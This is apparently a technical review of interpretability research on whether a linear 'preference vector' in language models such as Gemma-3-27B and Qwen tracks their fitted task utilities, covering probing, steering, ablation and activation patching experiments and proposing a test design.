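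For some tasks the utilities are much noisier. When the researchers repeated the procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the overall correlation was 0.915, but the probe did poorly on topics related to safety. The model refused about 35% of harmful requests, and refusals leave fewer usable choices to fit. The probe predicted these topics better when they were left out of its training data than when they were included. Poor generalization would have the opposite effect, so the researchers attribute the poor results to noisy utilities.

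Accuracy on pairs also has a ceiling. If a model chooses one task over another 60% of the time, no method can correctly predict more than 60% of its individual choices between them. The 82.9% accuracy of Ren and colleagues' probes should therefore be compared with the 84.6% that the fitted utilities achieved.

### One direction or several?

Different probe weights can give similar predictions, so a probe that predicts well may not have found a stable direction. To see how much the direction depends on the choice of tasks, Gilg and colleagues removed one of the five collections from Gemma's 4,000 training tasks, refitted the utilities and the probe, and compared them with the originals.

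| Collection left out | Share of tasks removed | Cosine with original probe | Correlation with original utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BailBench | 10% | 0.959 | 0.990 |
| WildChat | 25% | 0.830 | 0.945 |
| STRESS-TEST | 15% | 0.801 | 0.974 |
| MATH | 25% | 0.748 | 0.935 |
| Alpaca | 25% | 0.705 | 0.931 |

Two random directions in a space of 5,376 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.705 is a strong resemblance, though it corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. Some resemblance is unavoidable because each new probe shares at least about three quarters of its training tasks with the original.

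Removing the 400 BailBench requests, which were chosen to provoke refusals, hardly changed the direction. This is some evidence that the preference vector is not just a harmlessness vector, but it was the smallest of the five removals. STRESS-TEST also contains problematic requests, so the probe could still have learned about harm from the remaining tasks.

Gilg and colleagues also looked for other directions that predicted the scores fitted to choices. They trained a probe, deleted the component of every activation along its direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. If only one direction held information about preferences, the second probe should have failed to predict the scores.

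The later probes did almost as well as the first on familiar topics, but accuracy on unseen topics collapsed as soon as the first direction was removed. This is probably because a model represents a task's topic, such as math or fiction, in many ways, and any of them will predict utilities as long as the topics stay the same. The first direction contains most of the information that generalizes to new topics. Gilg and colleagues claim that such a direction exists, not that it is the only one, and a second direction predicted utilities under persona prompts nearly as well as the first.

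In Gemma, a probe on the second layer already reaches a correlation of about 0.6, before the network has done much processing. Much of that correlation probably comes from vocabulary. Accuracy then rises smoothly and levels off between layers 26 and 35. From about layer 26 onward, the probes point in similar directions, and a probe from one of these layers works on another. Probes from early layers are close to perpendicular to them.

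### Preference, truth and assent

The preference vector separates true statements from false ones, which suggests that it might represent something broader than a preference between tasks. Gilg and colleagues tested it on 500 true and 500 false statements that both models could classify reliably. The average reading was higher for true statements, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the readings are roughly normally distributed, a random true statement gets a higher reading than a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen.

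None of the probes was trained on truth, including the one on the text encoder, which did about as well on this test as the others. True and false statements evidently differ in ways that a probe trained on utilities can detect without any chatbot's activations.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, suggest why a preference direction might track truth. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed opinions such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and recorded its activations just before it answered. A principal component analysis of the activations for 134 opinions, balanced between support and opposition, produced one dominant axis. At layer 28 of 48, this axis explained 26% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answers.

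They then used the same method to extract one axis from a task where the model judged whether words like "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative, and another from a task where it judged whether statements about the order of the alphabet were right or wrong. The same activations' positions on the opinion axis correlated at 0.96 with their positions on the word axis and at 0.995 with those on the alphabet axis. They concluded that the model represents "good" and "true" on one scale, which they named the valence-assent axis. They found similar axes in eight models.

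The correlation of 0.995 overstates how close the axes are. Suppose two axes both place right statements near 1 and wrong statements near −1, with unrelated scatter of 0.1 around those points. The statements' positions on the two axes would correlate at 0.99, even though the axes share only the separation between right and wrong statements. Comparing the axes directly is a stricter test. Lu and colleagues did this for the opinion task in two answer formats, support or oppose and a rating from 0 to 9, and found a correlation of 0.76.

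Their steering results are more persuasive. Steering along the opinion axis changed the model's choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on its choice between "apple" and "banana". It also changed the model's reasoning. The steered model argued that "i" comes before "h" to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. In smaller models, the axis followed the model's own answers more closely than the right answers. These findings suggest that the axis is more likely to represent what the model is about to endorse than what is true.

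The preference vector could be a direction of this kind. Gilg and colleagues read it at the end of a request, where the model would be endorsing the request itself. A direction for "I will do this" would separate tasks that the model accepts from those it refuses, and so would predict many of its choices. It would less easily explain the experiments on cheese and math, where the model would normally agree to every task but the probe still tracks which ones it favors. However, assent might come in degrees, and a graded willingness to do a task is hard to distinguish from a preference for it. The two directions come from different models, whose activation spaces have no common coordinates. To measure the angle between them, researchers would need to find both in one model.

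### Emotions and hidden valence

Pleasantness is another property that a preference direction might reflect. In 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for directions that represent emotions. As Williams describes the method, they collected short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average for the other emotions. The main axis of variation among the resulting directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. As the painkiller dose a user reported taking rose to dangerous levels, the model's activations shifted along this axis.

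Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, summarize Sofroniew and colleagues as showing that the emotion directions both predict and influence Claude's preferences. A probe trained on utilities could therefore be detecting the emotional tone of a task.

Emotional tone and preference should differ in some cases, though. A model might often choose to write sad stories, for example. Williams notes that Claude uses the same emotion directions for the user, fictional characters and itself. A sad story would therefore score low on a direction that tracks whichever emotion is relevant, but high on a preference direction.

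It is also uncertain whether the emotion directions represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that they may be proxies for the situation a text describes, such as being cornered or out of options. Steering along a proxy would still work wherever the situation and the emotion occur together.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested a simpler explanation using static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to occur near one another. Averaging the vectors of the words in a story was enough to identify its emotion, even on new topics and in stories that never named the emotion. For example, a story about desperation can avoid the word and still mention an arrest, a lost job and a departed wife. Sofroniew and colleagues haven't released their stories, so the paper tested their procedure on new ones. The result affects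 the evidence from reading the directions but not the evidence from steering. It also supports Gilg and colleagues' decision to include a text baseline.

Success is another property that could be confused with preference. Williams reviews a study in which Han and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to navigate a maze where some squares brought a reward and others a penalty. The difference between activations at good and bad endings gave a direction that also tracked whether the model had answered math questions correctly. Its cosine with the main emotion axis was only 0.12. Williams points out that a calm chess player can track who is winning without feeling pleasure or displeasure. A model could likewise represent how well a task is going separately from how much it favors the task.

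Berg and Kaiser ruled out the text as an explanation. They made a valence vector from short first-person passages about positive states, such as contentment, and negative ones, such as dread. Without steering, a model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and wrote a few sentences about each visit. They had the model process the finished text again, adding the vector only during the visits to one zone. Then they switched the vector off and asked the model to choose which zone to continue in.

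The words were identical in every condition, so a text encoder would give the same output each time. The conditions differed only in the key-value cache, which stores the results of earlier processing that a model uses as it continues a text. In five of the seven models tested, a positive vector made the model more likely to choose the zone and a negative one made it less likely, in proportion to the vector's strength. Random directions had much smaller effects.

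One of the two models without a robust effect was Gemma-3-27B, the model in which the preference vector has been studied most thoroughly. The valence of emotional passages and the preference between tasks may be different things in Gemma. But Berg and Kaiser may also have added their valence vector too late in the network for it to have much effect. They added it at layer 31, while Gilg and colleagues found that steering in Gemma worked mainly between layers 17 and 26.

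Where the effect appeared, it stayed about the same when the passages described another person's visit to the zone, and it changed the model's predictions of a third person's choices just as much. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model stores the valence as a property of the place and applies it regardless of who is choosing. This resembles an evaluation of the place more than a memory of a mood.

They also traced the effect through the training of one model, OLMo-2-32B. It was nearly absent when the model had only learned to predict text, and still small after the model had learned to imitate good answers. Most of it appeared during direct preference optimization, a stage that trains a model to favor better answers over worse ones. Gemma's activations, however, predicted many of the chatbot's preferences even before any chatbot training. If the two models develop alike, a network may hold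 information about what is good or bad well before that information guides its choices.

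## Does steering along the direction move the fitted scores?

Steering along the preference vector can reverse nearly any choice Gemma-3-27B makes between two tasks, but it has almost no effect on Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe predicts Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Neither experiment fitted new utilities under steering, so any conclusion about the scores is an inference from individual choices.

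### Why steering must treat options differently

In Thurstone's formula, a push that adds the same amount c to both options cancels:

(μ_i + c) − (μ_j + c) = μ_i − μ_j

Steering could therefore greatly raise a language model's utility for every task without changing any of its choices. This also holds in Buchanan and Foster's random-utility model, so it doesn't depend on assuming a normal distribution.

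Steering the two tasks in opposite directions does change the model's choices. Suppose task A's utility is 0.5 higher than task B's and the noise on each task has a standard deviation of 1, so the denominator in Thurstone's formula is √2.

| Change in utility | Gap between A and B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 64% |
| Add 1 to both | 0.5 | 64% |
| Add 1 to A, subtract 1 from B | 2.5 | 96% |
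| Subtract 1 from A, add 1 to B | −1.5 | 14% |

The cancellation applies only to the options that steering makes more attractive. If the model can also refuse both tasks, making both more attractive gives it less reason to refuse. This may partly explain why steering Gemma along the preference vector throughout a prompt also affects refusals.

### Opposite pushes on two tasks

Gilg and colleagues applied opposite pushes of this kind to the tokens of two tasks at layer 23 of Gemma. Their 150 pairs included benign and harmful tasks. They ran every pair in both orders, with each task in both roles, so the model would choose the "steered" task half the time if steering had no effect.

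With a push of 6% of the average length of the residual vectors, Gemma chose the steered task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when the signs were reversed. These figures leave out refusals, which stayed near their usual rate. Pushes of the same size along random directions had no effect. The effect of steering was about as large when one task was harmful and the other benign, so the push could overcome a strong existing preference.

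Thurstone's formula, with a noise of 1 on each task, requires a utility gap of 2.33 × √2, or about 3.3, for a 99% chance of choosing one task over the other. Steering would have to add at least 1.6 to one task's utility and subtract as much from the other's. The true figure would be higher because many of the pairs started with a gap that steering had to overcome.

Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the range of strengths after seeing results. They had picked layer 23 in an earlier trial with 50 pairs and strengths up to 5%, and they extended the range to 6% after looking at the 150 pairs, so the exact endpoints are exploratory. But the difference between the two signs was already 0.94 at 5%, so the finding doesn't depend on the extension. They didn't go much further because the model's answers became less coherent, though about 90% still passed a coherence check at 10%. Two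 pairs appeared in both the trial and the main set, and 38 of the 150 pairs contained a task from the trial.

Pushing only one of the two tasks gave a swing of 0.50. If each push only added to or subtracted from a task's utility, Thurstone's formula would predict a larger swing of 0.65 to 0.75, based on the results from pushing both tasks. Half the push should give more than half the swing because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1.

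On pairs of benign tasks, nearly all of the effect came from pushing a task down, and pushing one up gave only a small boost. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already values most of these tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase. Thurstone's formula, however, sets no upper limit on utility. Under the formula, adding 1 to a task's utility should raise its chance of being chosen as much as subtracting 1 lowers it, averaged over both members of each pair. Equal pushes along the direction therefore don't seem to change utility equally, and the size of the change may depend on the task's starting utility.

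*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the earlier report from the same project, found a much weaker effect. The researchers tested steering on 300 borderline pairs, where Gemma chose each task between 20% and 80% of the time without steering. At the best strength, 3%, steering shifted the choice by about 17 percentage points, compared with less than one point on average for random directions.

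Borderline pairs should be the easiest to shift, because Thurstone's curve is steepest near 50%. Moving a pair from 50% to 67% requires changing each task's utility by only about 0.3. The earlier report left open why the effect was weak. The later experiments suggest it was weak because the probe came from layer 31, and steering works best several layers before that.

### Why the best layers differ

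Gilg and colleagues tried steering Gemma at 20 layers, each with its own probe. The effect was concentrated between layers 17 and 26 and collapsed above layer 35. The probe predicts utilities best at layer 32, well after the layers where steering had most of its effect.

To test this, they showed Gemma a pair of tasks in one order and recorded the residual stream at the token that closes the user's message. Then they reversed the order and pasted in the recorded activations at the same token. If those activations encoded the choice, Gemma should switch to the other task. It almost never did when they pasted at layer 24 or earlier. From layer 28 to layer 34 it switched more than half the time, and at layer 35 the effect nearly disappeared.

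This suggests that the network first evaluates the tasks at their own tokens and then gathers the result at the end of the message. By layer 32, it is too late for steering on a task's tokens to have much effect. Probes on layers well past 35 still predict utilities, although steering there no longer changes the choice. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it means that a researcher who steers at the layer with the most accurate probe could wrongly conclude that the direction has no influence.

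### The failure on Qwen

The probe predicted the fitted utilities better in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma, but steering had much less effect in Qwen. The correlation between predictions and fitted utilities was 0.946 at layer 38 of Qwen and 0.874 at the layer used to steer Gemma. At a strength of 5%, pushing the two tasks in opposite directions produced a swing of 0.06 in Qwen and 0.94 in Gemma.

This pilot study used ten pairs of tasks, which is enough to rule out an effect as large as Gemma's at the layers tested, but not enough to tell a small effect from none. At layer 38, the swing did not rise steadily as steering got stronger. It stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 across the strengths tested, which went up to twice the average length of the residual vectors.

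Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's architecture may be responsible. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They cite work by Fayyaz and colleagues as evidence that steering along a single direction has weaker effects in such models, and that methods that account for the routing can restore control. They didn't try those methods on Qwen, so this explanation is untested.

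The choice of layers may also matter. The pilot tested six layers of Qwen, at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90% of the network's depth. In Gemma, which has 62 layers, steering works best between about 27% and 42% depth, so the pilot skipped the corresponding part of Qwen. Depth may not correspond exactly between different architectures, and Gemma still showed some effect at around half depth, where Qwen's swing was only 0.02. But testing layers 13 to 20 in Qwen would be an easy way to check whether the choice of layers matters.

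The probe may also have found a direction that predicts well but steers poorly, a gap that Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness and sentiment. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B when the model was given conflicting instructions, such as to write in JSON and to write in plain text. Steering along the direction that best separated the cases raised the paper's measure of steering success only from 0.132 to 0.156, and it introduced refusals and repetition. An average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict, raised the measure to 0.530. Gilg and colleagues could run a similar comparison on Qwen by steering along the average activation for liked tasks minus the average for disliked ones.

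If none of these changes works, the most natural conclusion is that Qwen's preference vector tracks something that accompanies preference but doesn't cause Qwen's choices. The pilot is too small to support that conclusion yet.

### Problems with ratings

Asking a model to rate tasks one at a time seems to avoid the cancellation problem. If steering makes a model like every task more, all its ratings can rise even though its choices stay the same. The earlier report tried this with 200 tasks. Steering on a task's tokens had no noticeable effect on its rating. Steering at the token that opens the model's answer had a clear effect in two of the three response formats, and steering during the answer gave nearly the same results. Ratings moved from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good".

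But steering at the start of an answer can raise a rating for reasons unrelated to preference. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how models judge general statements such as "Lions have manes". They had six models rate how acceptable each statement was, along with factors such as how true it was and how striking the property was. For each factor, they found a direction in the activations and tested whether steering along it changed the acceptability rating.

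Most of these questions used the same scale, from −3 to +3, so at the point just before a model answers, the direction for a factor partly encodes the number the model is about to give. Pushing along any of these directions at that point raises the rating, whatever the factor means. For example, directions for "striking" and "true" would both seem to make statements more acceptable, because both encode high numbers.

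Abassy and colleagues avoided this by steering at a token before the instructions about the answer format. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at that token can't contain information about a scale that appears later. They also included a factor, "overreach", that should lower the rating, because a high score means that a statement claims too much. A direction that encoded only high numbers would raise the rating instead. Steering toward overreach lowered the rating in all six models.

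In the earlier report on Gemma, steering changed the ratings only when applied at the start of the answer or during it, where it could simply make the model give higher numbers. Steering on the task's tokens, which does change choices, didn't change the ratings. A preference vector trained on choices may encode high numbers less than a direction trained on ratings does, but the result is still weak evidence about preference. A good check would be to ask the model how much it would dislike each task. If steering lowers that rating, the effect isn't just a tendency to give higher numbers.

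Choices can have a similar problem, because steering might favor the answer "A" or the most recently mentioned option. Gilg and colleagues dealt with this by presenting the options in both orders. In their experiment with two zones, Berg and Kaiser also reversed the question, asking which zone the model would rather avoid. The effect changed sign in every model that had shown one with the original question, as it should if steering affects how the model values the zone.

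Abassy and colleagues also tested whether their pushes were realistic. Instead of applying a fixed push, they moved statements that scored low on a factor to where high-scoring statements sit along that factor's direction. This raised acceptability by up to 1.79 points when the factor was how true a statement was. When the factor was how striking a statement was, the effect was at most 0.07 points, although a fixed push along that direction had a clear effect in every model. So a strong push can make a direction look important even when the natural differences along it hardly matter. The same test on Gemma would move one task to another task's position along the preference vector. If the choice changed about as much as the two tasks' utilities differ, the natural differences along the direction would be large enough to account for the preferences.

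### What the steering studies leave out

These experiments show that steering can change which of two options a model picks, but not whether its other preferences stay the same. To find out, researchers would have to refit the preference factor under steering, which no published study appears to have done. Berg and Kaiser's two zones give only a single gap, so there is no scale to refit.

At least three mechanisms could produce the same change in a single choice. In the example with four tasks, the spreadsheet has a utility of −0.5. Suppose the noise on each task has a standard deviation of 1, and steering raises the spreadsheet's chance of beating the short story from 14% to 36%. Steering may have raised the spreadsheet's utility by 1. It may instead act as a signal to pick the spreadsheet in a quarter of trials, whatever the alternative is, and have no effect in the rest. Or it may leave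 the spreadsheet's utility unchanged and increase the standard deviation of its noise to 4.

| Spreadsheet against | No steering | Utility rises by 1 | "Pick this" signal | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short story | 14% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Fix a bug | 24% | 50% | 43% | 40% |
| Draft a scam email | 64% | 86% | 73% | 55% |

Comparisons with the short story alone can't distinguish these explanations, but comparisons with all three tasks can. Very strong steering makes them hard to distinguish even then, because when the steered task wins 99% of the time, a large increase in utility looks almost the same as a signal to pick that task.

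Steering might also scale preferences instead of shifting them. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) steered the preference for "men and women" over "women and men" in several languages. Steering mainly changed how strongly a model favored the order it already preferred. In Turkish, where the model preferred "women and men", steering weakened that preference. If steering affected task preferences in the same way, it might halve every utility, lowering those of popular tasks and raising those of unpopular ones without making tasks more attractive overall.

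The closest existing study to a full test measures something other than preference. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how readily models recommend an action. They wrote 1,880 questions about whether using a tool would help in a situation, such as using a humidifier in a dry room. A fixed rule gave each question an evidence score from −3 to 3. For each model, they then fitted

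chance of answering yes = σ( a × (evidence − τ) )

where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 50% at zero. The slope a is how well the model distinguishes good actions from bad ones, and τ is how much evidence it needs before it is as likely to say yes as no.

Researchers steered four models toward saying yes, trained a copy of each to imitate its steered version, and fitted the curve again on new questions. In Qwen3-8B, τ fell from 2.33 to −2.11, while a changed only from 0.47 to 0.55. Steering along a random direction changed τ by 0.04.

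Such a test can also easily mislead. When Dong and colleagues reversed the questions so that "no" meant that the model should act, most of the shift changed sign. On yes-or-no questions, the training had therefore mostly strengthened a preference for the word "yes". When they steered sixteen models directly and tested them on a separate set of questions about using tools, eleven moved significantly toward acting. Only four passed both controls, which compared the effect with that of other directions of the same size and checked that it wasn't due to directions for refusal, sycophancy or engagement. Their τ also describes a model's general readiness to act, so it is more like a respondent score than an option score.

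### A proposed test

The design below is a proposal that combines methods from these studies.

1. **Fit the original scores.** Collect choices among the same tasks in several contexts, such as different wordings, languages and personas. Fit utilities in each context, and use them to estimate a factor with an option score for each task and a loading for each context. Train the preference vector on other tasks, so that the test doesn't reuse its training data.
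2. **Choose the tasks to steer.** Randomly divide the tasks into a group to steer and a group to leave alone. The unsteered tasks, called anchors, should run from very unpopular to very popular.
3. **Steer weakly.** Apply the vector only to the tokens of the steered tasks, at a layer and at several strengths chosen in advance.
4. **Collect new choices.** Compare each steered task with many anchors in every context. Use both orders, and sometimes ask which task the model would rather skip.
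5. **Refit on the same scale.** Hold the anchors' utilities at their original values, and estimate a new utility and a new noise level for each steered task. Then estimate the factor again.
6. **Repeat with control directions.** Use random directions of the same size, as well as directions for properties such as harmlessness, length and truth.

The anchors are necessary because utilities have no natural zero or unit. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scales of ability also have to be fixed by convention. A common convention is to set the average at zero, as *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) does for each model and each set of outcomes. Centering utilities this way would distort the results of steering. If steering raised the spreadsheet's utility by 1 and left the other three tasks alone, the average would rise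 by 0.25. After centering, the spreadsheet would seem to rise by 0.75, and the other tasks would each seem to fall by 0.25. If steering raised all four tasks equally, centering would hide the change. Dong and colleagues didn't have this problem, because their rule fixed the evidence scale before any model answered.

Weak steering keeps the results interpretable. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly two models favored text that showed a target concept over text that showed its opposite. This preference, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities), rose roughly linearly for small pushes and then flattened out. Larger pushes also made the models more likely to write incoherent or irrelevant text. In the proposed test, doubling a small push should roughly double the change in a task's utility. If it doesn't, the push may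 already be too strong, or the direction may not affect utility in a simple way.

Some of the control directions should have a meaning. Berg and Kaiser compared their valence vector with directions for indoor and outdoor, large and small, and fast and slow. Some of these directions made a zone less attractive whether the push was positive or negative, which suggests a general aversion to disturbed activations. Comparing positive and negative pushes would reveal this aversion, but researchers who used pushes of only one sign could mistake it for a change in preference.

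Plotting the new utilities of the steered tasks against their old ones would then show what steering did:

new utility = k × old utility + d

If steering raises every steered task's score by the same amount, k stays at 1 and d equals that amount. If steering only strengthens or weakens existing preferences, k changes and d stays near zero. Gilg and colleagues suspect a ceiling for popular benign tasks, which would appear as smaller increases at the top of the scale.

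Comparing contexts would show whether steering changes the option scores. In the example with four tasks, the assistant has a loading of 1.0 and the teacher 0.8. If steering adds 1 to the spreadsheet's option score, the spreadsheet's utility should rise by 1 for the assistant and by 0.8 for the teacher. If steering acts after the persona has evaluated the task, the utility might rise by 1 for both. Telling these two cases apart requires precise estimates, with utilities measured in units of the same noise level in every context. It would be easier with contexts that have very different loadings.

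We would have good evidence that the direction and the factor match if steering changed the fitted scores in proportion to the loadings and kept the anchors in their original order, while the control directions had no similar effect. If the steered tasks won more often but no single increase in utility could explain their results against all the anchors, the direction would affect choices without moving the fitted scores.

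## Does the model depend on the direction when nobody steers it?

In tests so far, Gemma-3-27B's ordinary choices barely depend on the preference vector. When Gilg and colleagues deleted the vector from the model's activations, 98 to 99% of choices stayed the same, even though adding it can reverse nearly any choice.

### Two pathways to one choice

Steering shows that a direction is sufficient to change a choice, but not that it is necessary for the model's ordinary choices. Similarly, pressing the instructor's brake pedal in a driving school's car stops the car, but removing that pedal would make no difference on a normal drive.

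Suppose a network stores each task's value in one entry of the residual stream and a copy 1% as large in another. A later layer adds the two entries to rate the task. The short story has a value of 1, the spreadsheet has a value of −0.5, and the noise on each task has a standard deviation of 1.

| Change | Rating of story | Rating of spreadsheet | Chance of choosing the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | −0.505 | 86% |
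| Subtract 2 from the story's copy, add 2 to the spreadsheet's | −0.99 | 1.495 | 4% |
| Delete the copy | 1 | −0.5 | 86% |
| Delete the main entry | 0.01 | −0.005 | 50% |

A direction along the copy predicts the utilities perfectly, and steering along it nearly reverses the choice. Only deleting it reveals that the model hardly uses it. To delete a direction v of length one, a researcher subtracts the activation's component along it:

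h becomes h − (v·h) × v

The reading along v is then zero, and readings along all perpendicular directions stay the same.

The side pathway can be inactive until someone intervenes. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a toy network in which one activation entry tracks the input but doesn't affect the output, while another can affect the output but normally stays at zero. A direction that combines the two seems to track the input and control the output. But copying the value along that direction from one input to another changes the output only by activating the second entry. Deleting such a direction also changes that entry, so a removal test can exaggerate the direction's role too.

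They found similar behavior in a real language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) highlights a comparison in their results. Copying one direction within a component of the network reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7%, but copying the whole component changed it by only 8%. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

The removal test comes from *Amnesic Probing* by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), who were concerned that a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), removing information that the model uses should lower its performance, and by more than removing the same amount of random information does.

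### Deleting the preference vector

Gilg and colleagues deleted the preference vector from every token's residual stream, at one or more layers, and had Gemma choose between the tasks again. For each pair, they took the most common answer from three runs and compared it with the answer Gemma gave with the vector intact. The two answers matched for 98 to 99% of pairs at every layer they tested, including layer 23, where steering works best, so removing the vector at the wrong layer doesn't explain why so few choices changed.

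They then did the same with five random directions, and agreement fell to between 75% and 96%. In amnesic probing, a model is taken to use a direction if removing it changes the model's behavior more than removing random directions does, but here the random directions had the larger effect. Chance variation between runs can't explain this, because the runs without the preference vector would have varied just as much.

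The result is also surprising because deleting a random direction from a 5,376-dimensional activation typically removes a component only about 1.4% as long as the activation itself. In the steering experiment, random pushes more than four times that size had no effect on choices. However, those pushes were applied only to the tasks' tokens, while the deletion affected every token, including those in the instructions.

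Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the choice is spread over many directions. The model can still choose without the preference vector, while deleting a random direction may disturb some of the directions it is using. They also offer a weaker alternative, that deleting any single dimension out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter. They consider this compatible with their data, but each random direction is also a single dimension, and deleting it did change choices, which counts against this alternative.

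Deleting a single direction can also change what other models write. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), deleting one direction reduced the number of answers showing a behavior the paper calls derailing from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 in a second set. Deleting a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) deleted a language direction in a small Qwen model that was writing Chinese. This did almost nothing in the early and middle layers, but at layer 24 it cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%.

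Neither explanation from Gilg and colleagues explains why the preference vector should matter *less* than a random direction. One possible reason is that deleting it removed less from Gemma's activations than deleting a random direction did. The best probe in Sadeghi and Becker's two-entry example cancels noise, so the noise varies only about a fifth as much along it as along a typical direction, and the preference vector may be similar. Measuring the size of each deletion would be an easy way to check this.

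Later layers might also recompute what an earlier deletion removed, using other information. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) guards against this by deleting the capitulation direction at three points in every layer, so the network can't write to it anywhere. A null result under that procedure would be stronger evidence that Gemma doesn't need the preference vector.

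### Copying a choice from another prompt

Gemma can do without the preference vector, but it seems to store its choice at the token that closes the user's message. When Gilg and colleagues patched that token at all layers at once, replacing its activations with those from a prompt with the tasks reversed, the choice flipped in 56.9% of 9,611 trials.

The pasted activations could carry information about which position to choose or which task to choose. To separate these, Gilg and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 200 starting prompts. Ordinary pasting flipped about 84% of choices. When they replaced both tasks in the receiving prompt with unrelated ones, pasting still flipped about 31%, so the activations must have carried something like "choose the second task", whatever that task was. The other 53 percentage points depended on the original tasks being present. Renaming the tasks from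 A and B to 1 and 2 made little difference, with 75% of choices still flipping. This split applies to the smaller experiment and can't simply be scaled down to the 56.9%.

The position part is a decision the model has already made, whereas a fitted option score is a value attached to a task wherever it appears. So even a perfect record of the choice at this token would correspond only partly to a preference factor.

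Patching also tests something different from removal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, classifies patching as a test of whether information is sufficient to produce a behavior. The patch replaced all 5,376 numbers at the token, so it doesn't show what the preference vector contributed. Gilg and colleagues could find out by pasting only the component along the vector, and then everything except that component. If the second patch flipped as many choices as the full one, the vector would add little to the stored choice.

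### Pushes of a natural size

The effects of steering along a direction and removing it are hard to compare when steering changes the activations much more than anything that occurs naturally. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, had Gemma-2-9B play a game in which it picks a number from 1 to 3 and scores that many points. In some prompts, picking 3 also brings a stated amount of pain, or picking 2 brings pleasure. They found a direction that separates the pleasure prompts from the pain prompts, and measured the model's logit for 2 minus its logit for 3.

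The margin started at 1.25. Steering by 200 units raised it to 2.19, and steering by −200 lowered it to −0.31, while removing the direction lowered it only to 1.125. Bianco and Shiller suspect that the model holds the relevant evidence in several places. But removal might have had less effect simply because it changes the activations less than steering by 200 units does. If the margin changed in proportion to the amount of steering, removing a natural value of 16 to 27 units along the direction would produce the whole drop. However, small amounts of steering had almost no effect, and some of these tests used few prompts, so the result is weak evidence either way.

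*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used pushes of a natural size. A model made fifteen moves in an 11 × 11 maze described in text, seeing only the neighboring squares. Partway through, an unavoidable wind carried it to a square worth either +15 or −15 points. In half of the episodes, an announcement three steps earlier named the kind of square it would land on. Each announced episode had an unannounced twin with the same maze, wind and random draws, so the twins differed only in what the model had been told.

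Li and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activations after bad outcomes from those after good ones. They then asked whether the direction measured how good the outcome was or something correlated with it.

### The same outcome told in two ways

If the direction measures the outcome, the format of the score shouldn't matter. Li and colleagues reported the score either as a number, such as "+15", or in a sentence about the wind adding fifteen points. They measured how often a good outcome had a higher reading than a bad one, where chance is 50%. In Qwen3-4B, a direction found with numbers was right 67.0% of the time on numbers and 64.8% on sentences, so it retained 87% (14.8 / 17.0) of its accuracy above chance. Directions in the other three models retained at least as much. Directions found with sentences transferred less well to numbers, retaining between 37% and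 88%.

An accuracy of 67% is low, given that the same models always answered correctly when asked whether their score had gone up or down. The direction captures only part of what the models can report about the outcome.

An episode's history made a larger difference than wording did. Li and colleagues found a direction in announced episodes and applied it to unannounced ones. The model received the same numerical report after the wind in both, but at that point the direction retained only 24 to 55% of its accuracy when applied to the unannounced episodes.

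| Model | Announced episodes, own direction | Unannounced episodes, own direction | Unannounced episodes, announced direction | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83% | 67% | 58% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 69% | 60% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 75% | 58% | 58% | 34% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 89% | 94% | 71% | 55% |

The loss has different causes in different models. In Gemma-3-4B, the direction from announced episodes does as well on unannounced episodes as the direction from the unannounced episodes themselves, so the loss comes from outcomes being harder to read in unannounced episodes. In GPT-oss-20B, unannounced outcomes are easy to read, but along a different direction. Both causes contribute in the Qwen models. Whatever the cause, a direction that measured only the outcome would have done equally well with and without an announcement.

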